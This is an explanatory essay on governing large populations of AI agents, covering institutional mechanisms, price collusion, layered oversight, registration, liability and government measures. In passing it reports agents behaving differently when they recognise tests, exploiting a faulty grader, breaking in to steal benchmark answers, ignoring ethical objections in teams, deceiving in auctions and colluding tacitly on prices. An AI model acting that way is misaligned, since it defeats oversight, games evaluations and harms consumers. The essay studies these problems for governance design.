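Designers can also build rules into software. In one test by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a security agent sent the message "BLOCK" about a malicious package, but the message was only advice, and the agent responsible for the release shipped the package anyway. If the software had required the security agent's approval for every release, the objection would have worked like Li Fan's, which he wrote on the edict itself.

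The biggest advantage of AI agents may be for research, because researchers can give matched populations the same models, tasks and resources and change only the rules. Historians can't rerun Athens without its audits. Törnberg proposes repeated trials that also test combinations of rules. For example, researchers could compare four populations of AI scientists: one with compulsory reviewing, one whose reviewers write their assessments before seeing each other's, one with both rules, and one with neither. That would show whether each rule still helps when the other is in place.

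Results may not last when developers replace the models, though, and Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that models can act differently when they recognise a test. Krier thinks designers can benefit when agents are unsure whether they are being tested. Any task might be a test and any colleague might be a duplicate, so the sensible policy for an agent is to act as if someone is always watching. This works only if agents can't tell tests from real work.

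### Are the problems the same for any kind of member?

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper by Phanish Puranam and colleagues at INSEAD, argues that any group with a goal must solve the same problems of organising, whatever kind of members it has. In an earlier paper, Puranam, Oliver Alexy and Markus Reitzig listed four such problems: dividing the work into tasks, assigning them, giving members a reason to do them, and giving members the information they need.

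The 1,642 runs that the working paper relies on come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studied seven popular agent systems. It identified 14 kinds of failure, such as repeating a finished step, ignoring another agent's input and failing to check the result. An AI model applied most of the failure labels, and the agents ran on models that are now old. Teams improved when the researchers redesigned them without changing the model, which supports the view that organisation matters.

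This is a weak test of the claim about universal problems, because the agents in each team shared a goal. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that such lists leave out the deception and leaks that can occur when agents have different principals. We can therefore learn little from the sorting about how to give members a reason to contribute, which is the problem Olson studied.

One of their cases fits the INSEAD argument well. An agent told its peers that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a short script. The group therefore failed to give the task to a member who could do it, a familiar problem in human organisations. But the usual solution, asking people what they can do, didn't work because the agent was wrong about its own abilities.

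Newer research suggests that broad categories of failure generalise more easily than specific ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into six broad categories and 26 specific failures. A sample of 50 runs contained all six categories but only about 81% of the specific failures. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives a new list of failures for each system from that system's records. On one benchmark, this method reproduced experts' labels better than the benchmark's handmade list did. Someone repairing a particular system probably needs a list that detailed.

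Törnberg is more cautious than the INSEAD paper and treats social theory only as a starting point for experiments. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested a shopping agent whose behavior supports this caution. A merchant told the agent an item would be back in stock in 18 days, while a warehouse record showed units available. The agent noticed the contradiction but gave up on the purchase. A theory of self-interested bargaining would predict that the buyer would challenge the seller, and a complaints procedure designed for buyers who do so would be little use to this agent.

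Theory about people was a better guide to the ratings on ERC-8004. Economists had already explained how reputation weakens online when people can easily create new identities, so a designer who knew that work could have predicted the trouble with the ratings. Theory seems most useful when it states which features of people a mechanism depends on, because designers can then check whether agents have them.

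### Can institutions make up for badly aligned members?

Pierucci and colleagues want safety to depend less on training and more on the rules that agents work under, because a capable model may develop goals its developers didn't intend. Others think institutions can't make up for badly aligned agents, because those agents will staff the institutions and look for gaps in the rules. Even Krier, who wants institutions to get much more attention, accepts that aligned models are still necessary.

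*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for the sceptical view. It compares single agents with teams running the same model on the same tasks. Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs based on real cases of alleged corporate misconduct. One, about a regional bank that wanted higher profits, was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which had pursued them through discriminatory lending.

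Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents gave better business advice than single agents, but their advice was less ethical. Human raters scored the ethics of the proposals they read at 0.72 out of 1 for single agents and 0.38 for teams. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethics, and some stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns.

Shen and colleagues then tried 90 different teams, varying their size, roles, hierarchy and connections, and found that structure made little difference. Changing the model often mattered much more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a sepsis treatment task, but stayed at 0.14 on a news recommendation task.

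In two of the three settings, better members helped more than reorganising the team. But most of the structures had no enforced ethical rules, and simple review steps didn't close the gap. Appointing a safety lead and writing down the requirements did restore good behaviour in *Aligning AI Teams*. The results are also evidence against relying on training alone, because Opus 4.1 behaved much better by itself than in a team.

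In an auction run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, deceptive buyers lost to honest buyers who bid more, and nobody had to detect the deception. The auction took sealed bids and always awarded the item to the highest authorised bid. This worked because software could check everything that determined the winner. A rule that awarded the item to the most deserving buyer would have given the deceptive agents a chance to win by lying about how deserving they were.

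The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. Krier suggests a checker that accepts an answer only if the records show that the agent obtained it by the intended route. Such a checker would have removed much of the reward for stealing answers, but it would have judged the answers only after the break-in. Preventing the break-in required either secure isolation or agents that would refuse to take part, and most of the agents on the board did take part.

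### Which mechanisms carry over?

These verdicts are provisional, and most of the mechanisms need some alteration.

| Mechanism | Verdict | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Separating those who request from those who approve | Carries over | Software can stop either agent from doing the other's job |
| Shared conventions, such as names for files | Carries over | Agents need only know the convention and gain from following it |
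| Sealed bids | Carries over | The result doesn't depend on trusting the bidders |
| Reputation | Carries over if altered | Attach the record to an operator and limit fake ratings |
| Fines | Carries over if altered | Make the operator pay, or reduce something the agent is trying to maximise |
| Fixed turns and quotas | Carries over if altered | Limit each operator, since copies could each claim a share |
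| Majority votes | Carries over if altered | Decide whom to count, and use voters with different models and evidence |
| Peer review | Carries over if altered | Require reviewers to check sources, and let software enforce their objections |
| Rotation in office | Carries over if altered | Change the model or operator, not just the running copy |
| Duties to contribute | Carries over if altered | Judge the quality of contributions, because quantity is cheap |
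| Consent to the rules | Carries over if altered | Ask the principals and the people affected |
| Threats to family, freedom or livelihood | Does not carry over | Agents have none of these |
| Departures as a warning of bad rules | Does not carry over | Agents confined to a system can't leave, so designers must look for harm themselves |

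## Who should govern large populations of AI agents, and through which bodies?

Most of these altered mechanisms need somebody with the authority to run them, whether that means keeping the operators' records, deciding which voters to count or collecting the fines. That authority can lie at three levels. The owner of a system sets the rules inside it, a platform or market sets rules for the agents that different owners bring to it, and public law binds both owners and platforms.

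### One complaint at three levels

Suppose six hotels in a seaside town sell rooms through the same booking platform. Each has an AI agent that can change its price every minute, and the agents never exchange messages. If the hotels competed hard, a room would cost about 80 euros a night. But the agents have learned that when one cuts its price, the others follow within minutes and nobody gains, so the price has settled at 110 euros, and a traveller who stays three nights pays about 90 euros more than they would under hard competition.

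Tacit collusion between AI agents is a realistic danger. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes research by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions changed how far prices rose.

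The traveller complains to her hotel first. Its owner can read the agent's records, rewrite its instructions or switch it off. The records show that the agent followed the owner's instructions to earn as much as possible without contacting competitors. The owner can't see the other agents' records, and has little reason to cut the price alone because the others would match the cut almost immediately.

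The platform sees all six prices and can change the rules for everyone. If it let agents change their prices only once a day, a hotel that cut its price would win extra guests for a day before the others responded, so competition might return. But suppose the platform takes 15% of every booking. At 80 euros a night, it earns 12,000 euros on 1,000 nights. At 110 euros, it earns 14,850 euros even if it sells only 900 nights, so it has a financial reason not to change the rules.

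That leaves public law. A court can order the hotels and the platform to hand over their records and pay compensation. But competition law in the United States and the European Union mainly forbids agreements between competitors, and firms that simply watch and match each other's prices generally don't break it. A legislature could extend the law to cover this, but courts would then have to estimate what the price should have been and decide how much the hotels, the platform and the companies that supplied the agents each owe.

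Baronchelli explains the difficulty in Hobbes's terms. An agent that acts within its authority binds the person who authorised it, whom Hobbes called the author. Each booking has an author on both sides, but nobody authorised the going price that every traveller has to pay.

Reid and colleagues sort systems by how much governance their agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may agree on rules for a shared environment, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. As shared governance decreases, the organisation that deploys an agent can do less by itself to prevent harm.

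### Markets designed for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want people to design markets for AI agents before such markets emerge by accident. They propose, among other things, separating these markets from the rest of the economy, for instance by giving agents their own currency and supervising its exchange for ordinary money. This supervision could slow the spread of a crash like the one in May 2010, when automated trading helped to make American share prices plunge and largely recover within about half an hour.

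But Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless. A hotel's agent, for example, has to deal with real guests. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single company decides how separate the market is. If each company gains by connecting its own agents to more customers, keeping the markets apart becomes a collective action problem.

They also propose an auction in which every user has the same budget, an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 credits, and bidding sets the price of an hour of processor time at 5 credits and the price of a database search at 2. Ana's agent buys 20 hours, and Ben's buys 10 hours and 25 searches. Each could have bought what the other did, so neither has a reason to envy the other, and the result passes what Dworkin called the envy test.

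Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. If Ben's agent works twice as efficiently as Ana's, it gets as much done in 10 hours as hers does in 20, and Ben has the searches as well. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that people without an agent would need some other way to have their preferences counted.

Governments could also use such markets for public missions by paying agents for progress towards a goal. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with small trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity grid. They cite Kirchherr and colleagues' criticisms of mission-led policies in general, including that officials oversimplify problems, favour particular industries and overlook harm to other goals. Agents may also find ways to collect the reward without achieving the goal, as did those that exploited a faulty grader in the mathematics experiment.

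### Can people oversee markets this fast?

Six agents that each change a price once a minute make 8,640 changes a day, too many for a person to approve. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose three layers of oversight. Programs watch the market and enforce basic rules, a second set of programs can freeze suspicious transactions and gather evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases.

In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) object to controlling algorithms with more algorithms, because each addition leaves people less room to decide. They want people to set and record every agent's objectives and to lead the audits. They also want the public to help design the rules, for example through local trials.

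These positions are partly compatible. People can decide that programs should freeze any price that doubles within a week, without approving each price. Such a rule would have stopped two booksellers' programs on Amazon in 2011, which kept responding to each other's prices until a biology textbook cost more than $23 million. It would not have prevented the hotels' much smaller increase.

The objection is stronger for cases that people never see. If the programs handle 10,000 complaints and pass 100 to human experts, the experts learn nothing about mistakes among the other 9,900. People could check for such mistakes by re-examining a random sample of the 9,900. If the programs wrongly dismissed 2% of those complaints, a sample of 200 would contain about four mistakes, enough to show that something was wrong.

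### Giving courts somebody to sue

Courts can't enforce rules if they don't know whom to summon. A company has to register a name and an address where anyone suing it can deliver legal papers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) proposes public registration for AI agents too. Anyone dealing with an agent would have a legal duty to check that its registration was valid. The government could then shut a harmful agent out of the market by revoking its registration, because law-abiding customers would have to stop dealing with it.

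Private registers can manage relations among their own members, but Hadfield thinks harm to outsiders requires a public one. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) prefers a voluntary scheme that offers legal protections to those who join. At its highest level, operators post a bond and accept a procedure for settling disputes. Operators who plan to cheat have the least reason to join, so the scheme would mainly protect customers who refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

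Although registration would help someone cheated by an anonymous agent, it would do little for the traveller, who knows which hotel took her money but can't show that it broke a rule. Another obstacle, according to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), is that few areas of law hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also propose regulatory markets. A government specifies the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that compete for customers. Each company chooses a regulator and follows its technical rules. These regulators could have more technical expertise than governments do, but companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient one. The government can withdraw that regulator's licence only if it can measure the results well enough to notice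 that they fall short. For hotel prices, it would need to know what rooms would cost under real competition.

### Principles and blueprints

Törnberg takes a more general approach, with seven principles for institutions of AI agents:

1. Those who benefit from a shared good should contribute to it.
2. Those with authority should account for how they use it, and others should be able to challenge them.
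3. Institutions should separate functions that need different standards of judgement.
4. Judgements should come from varied and independent sources.
5. Institutions should encourage criticism and correct mistakes.
6. People should choose the purposes and acceptable risks, and agents should choose the methods.
7. People should test the rules and revise them.

The second principle bears most directly on who should govern. In Törnberg's example, an AI editor of a scientific journal keeps its authority only while it performs well. It records the reasons for its decisions, and authors can appeal to an independent body. Törnberg concedes that judging editors by past performance can entrench those already in charge, and that an appeal body may repeat the editors' biases.

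Törnberg has put five of the principles into practice in MoltJournal, a not-for-profit journal for AI research agents. Its rules are in a machine-readable file, and a public log records its decisions. The journal assesses a claim's soundness separately from its importance, and it can correct papers after publication. Törnberg discloses that he designed and runs the journal, and his paper reports no results from it. The five principles leave out human control over purposes and the revision of rules, so the journal does not fully test his ideas about authority.

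*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) begins with a complete blueprint of a society's institutions. The sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that every lasting society has to obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Each of these functions divides into four, giving sixteen institutions, and Ruan divides each institution into four again to get 64 features. Ruan found at most 19% of these features, or about 12, in the community around the agent program OpenClaw. The community had built plenty of software but had almost no active governance and no way for its few institutions to work together.

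The list of 64 features is useful for spotting what may be missing, but it comes from a theory about human societies, so it doesn't establish that agents need all of them. Researchers would have to show that agents do better when more of the features are present. Ruan accepts another objection, that Parsons expected societies to hold together, whereas deceptive agents would look for ways around their institutions. Ruan therefore intends the blueprint as a design rather than a prediction, and it relies on enforcement that works even when agents don't want to comply.

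### One authority, a few platforms or many centres

These proposals can fit different distributions of power. A single authority might govern all agents, each of a few platforms might govern its own agents, or several centres of authority might make and enforce rules with some independence, which is called polycentric governance.

| Arrangement | Risk of capture by special interests | Speed | Disputes across borders |
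|---|---|---|---|
| Single authority | Whoever captures it controls everything | Fast for simple cases, but others may have to queue | One place to complain, if every country accepts it |
| A few platforms | Owners already have a stake in the outcome | Fast inside each platform | Nobody can settle a dispute between platforms |
| Polycentric governance | Harder to capture every body, though some may still fall | Slow when several bodies have to agree | Workable if countries settle in advance who decides |

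Baronchelli thinks the second arrangement is the most likely. Each platform would govern its own agents tightly, with no authority above the platforms, like Edo Japan with its domains but no shogun. He prefers to give different powers to different institutions, as already happens in markets.

Experience with social media also counts against leaving everything to platforms. Gowder (2023), in *The Networked Leviathan*, asks how Facebook could have failed to know that people were using it to promote genocide against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Gowder answers that a distant company struggles to gather local knowledge, much as Hayek argued that central planners do. Gowder proposes democratic and polycentric institutions through which ordinary people can influence the company's decisions. A single world authority would face the same difficulty with local knowledge on a larger scale, and no existing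 government could act as one.

Suppose the traveller lives in Canada, the hotels are in Portugal and a company in Singapore runs the platform. Under polycentric governance, the Portuguese competition authority could investigate the prices, a Canadian consumer agency could take up her complaint, and the platform could slow down price changes. If one of them did nothing, the others could still act. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* describes this kind of resilience as an expected benefit of having several centres.

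If each of the three bodies independently catches half of all harmful prices, together they will catch 87.5% of them. They will catch fewer if they all rely on the platform's data, because they will then tend to miss the same cases. Having three bodies also puts more honest hotels under suspicion. If each body independently suspects 10% of honest hotels, at least one will suspect about 27% of them.

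The three might also reach conflicting decisions. CeRAI's *Governing AI Agents* lists cross-border disputes among five issues that are still contested. Valencia's irrigators handled a smaller version of this problem by having the canals' syndics jointly make decisions that affected every canal. Countries could similarly agree that the authority where the hotels are located decides whether the prices are lawful, and that the others help enforce its decision.

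Some evidence supports this combination of independence and joint decisions. In the review by Cox and colleagues, communities with several levels of organisation succeeded more often than the rest. However, those communities managed forests and water, and a market where prices change every minute may leave less time to consult. Having many centres also does not guarantee good governance. Almeida and colleagues describe AI governance as already polycentric, but weak and fragmented, and warn that a network of technical experts could still exclude the public.

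### Who sets the goals and who may object?

Baronchelli proposes judging any arrangement by whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

People can't use such a right if they don't notice the harm. In December 2025 Anthropic ran a marketplace in which AI agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. In some runs, each employee had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model in one simulated run and $38 with the weaker one in another. Employees with the weaker model got worse deals but rated them almost as fair as employees with the stronger model rated theirs. A regulator would therefore have to look for unfair outcomes in addition to handling complaints, perhaps by rerunning a sample of deals with different agents.

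Somebody also has to decide which outcomes are fair. Almeida and colleagues recommend recording each agent's objective. These records would show that the hotels wanted to make a profit, which is lawful, but they wouldn't show whether travellers should pay less at the hotels' expense. Törnberg notes that experiments can reveal whether agents follow a given objective, but not whether the objective is legitimate.

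The hotels, their staff and the travellers have different interests, and some residents may prefer high prices that keep visitors away. An elected legislature has a better claim than the platform to choose between these interests, because voters can remove its members. But the Canadian traveller can't vote in Portugal. She needs a right to complain that doesn't depend on citizenship, and a decision-maker who doesn't earn a commission on her room.

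### Can a group of agents be responsible?

If no single agent caused the harm, perhaps the law could hold the whole group responsible. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List says that to count as an agent, a group must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a public space does not.

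List is concerned with responsibility gaps, in which harm occurs but nobody can trace it to a particular person's action. The law fills some of these gaps by holding a company liable even when no manager or employee is. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend treating a coordinated system of AI agents as one accountable entity.

The hotels' agents probably do not meet List's conditions for a group agent. Each pursues its own hotel's profit, and the price they arrive at results from their separate choices, like the movement of a crowd. The agents on the OpenAI message board come closer to meeting the conditions, because they shared records and many of them worked together towards a common aim.

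Treating the agents as a single agent would add little, because OpenAI could be held responsible for all of them. It would matter more if they had belonged to 700 different customers. But a court can take a company's assets, and List asks what the equivalent would be for AI. A group of agents has no money to pay with unless somebody has set some aside.

Joint liability could fill the gap without creating a new legal person. Suppose the damage is 70,000 euros. If each of the 700 customers owes only an equal share, the victim has to bring 700 claims for 100 euros each. Under joint liability, the victim can claim the full amount from any one customer, who then has to recover the others' shares from them. This makes compensation more likely, but one customer could have to pay the full amount for something that other customers' agents had planned. A compulsory fund that every operator pays into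 would spread the cost more fairly.

Some governments are considering legal personhood, which would let an AI-run company own property, sue and be sued. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill for companies that humans own and agents run, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. Businesses might be more willing to deal with agents they could sue. But owners could use such a company to escape liability, for example by taking out its profits so that victims could sue only a company with no money. Hadfield and colleagues think existing law may be able to hold people accountable without giving agents rights. That seems the safer starting point, because victims could still hold the owners liable.

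### What governments had issued by December 2026

Official documents on groups of agents mostly offer guidance. The Australian government's August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues gives organisations practical advice on risks and controls. For each risk, it identifies who can act or, if nobody can, describes the gap. It makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything.

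Singapore has issued a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Ruan considers it and similar frameworks broadly adequate for agents that one organisation designs and controls, but not for agents that belong to many different owners and meet on the open internet.

The United States has concentrated on technical standards. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, announced its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols that let agents work securely and communicate with each other. The initiative's stated aims also include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Standards can help agents from different companies work together, but they don't determine who should pay when their interactions cause harm.

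The European Union has gone further by making binding law. Its AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to be registered (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). This covers a narrow class of systems rather than agents in general, and the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties until at least December 2027.

| Measure | Main purpose | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's report on multi-agent systems | Help organisations identify risks and controls | None |
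| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Advise organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary |
| US agent standards initiative | Develop common technical standards | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act's registration requirement | Make some high-risk systems known to regulators | Binding, with the high-risk duties postponed |
| Argentine and Delaware proposals | Create companies that AI agents can run | Proposals when Hadfield and colleagues described them in August 2026 |

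Guidance can gain some force indirectly. A platform can require its users to follow a standard, and a court may treat a company that ignored well-known advice as careless. But none of these measures gives the traveller a right to her 90 euros. She would have to rely on ordinary consumer and competition law, which legislators wrote for prices that people set.
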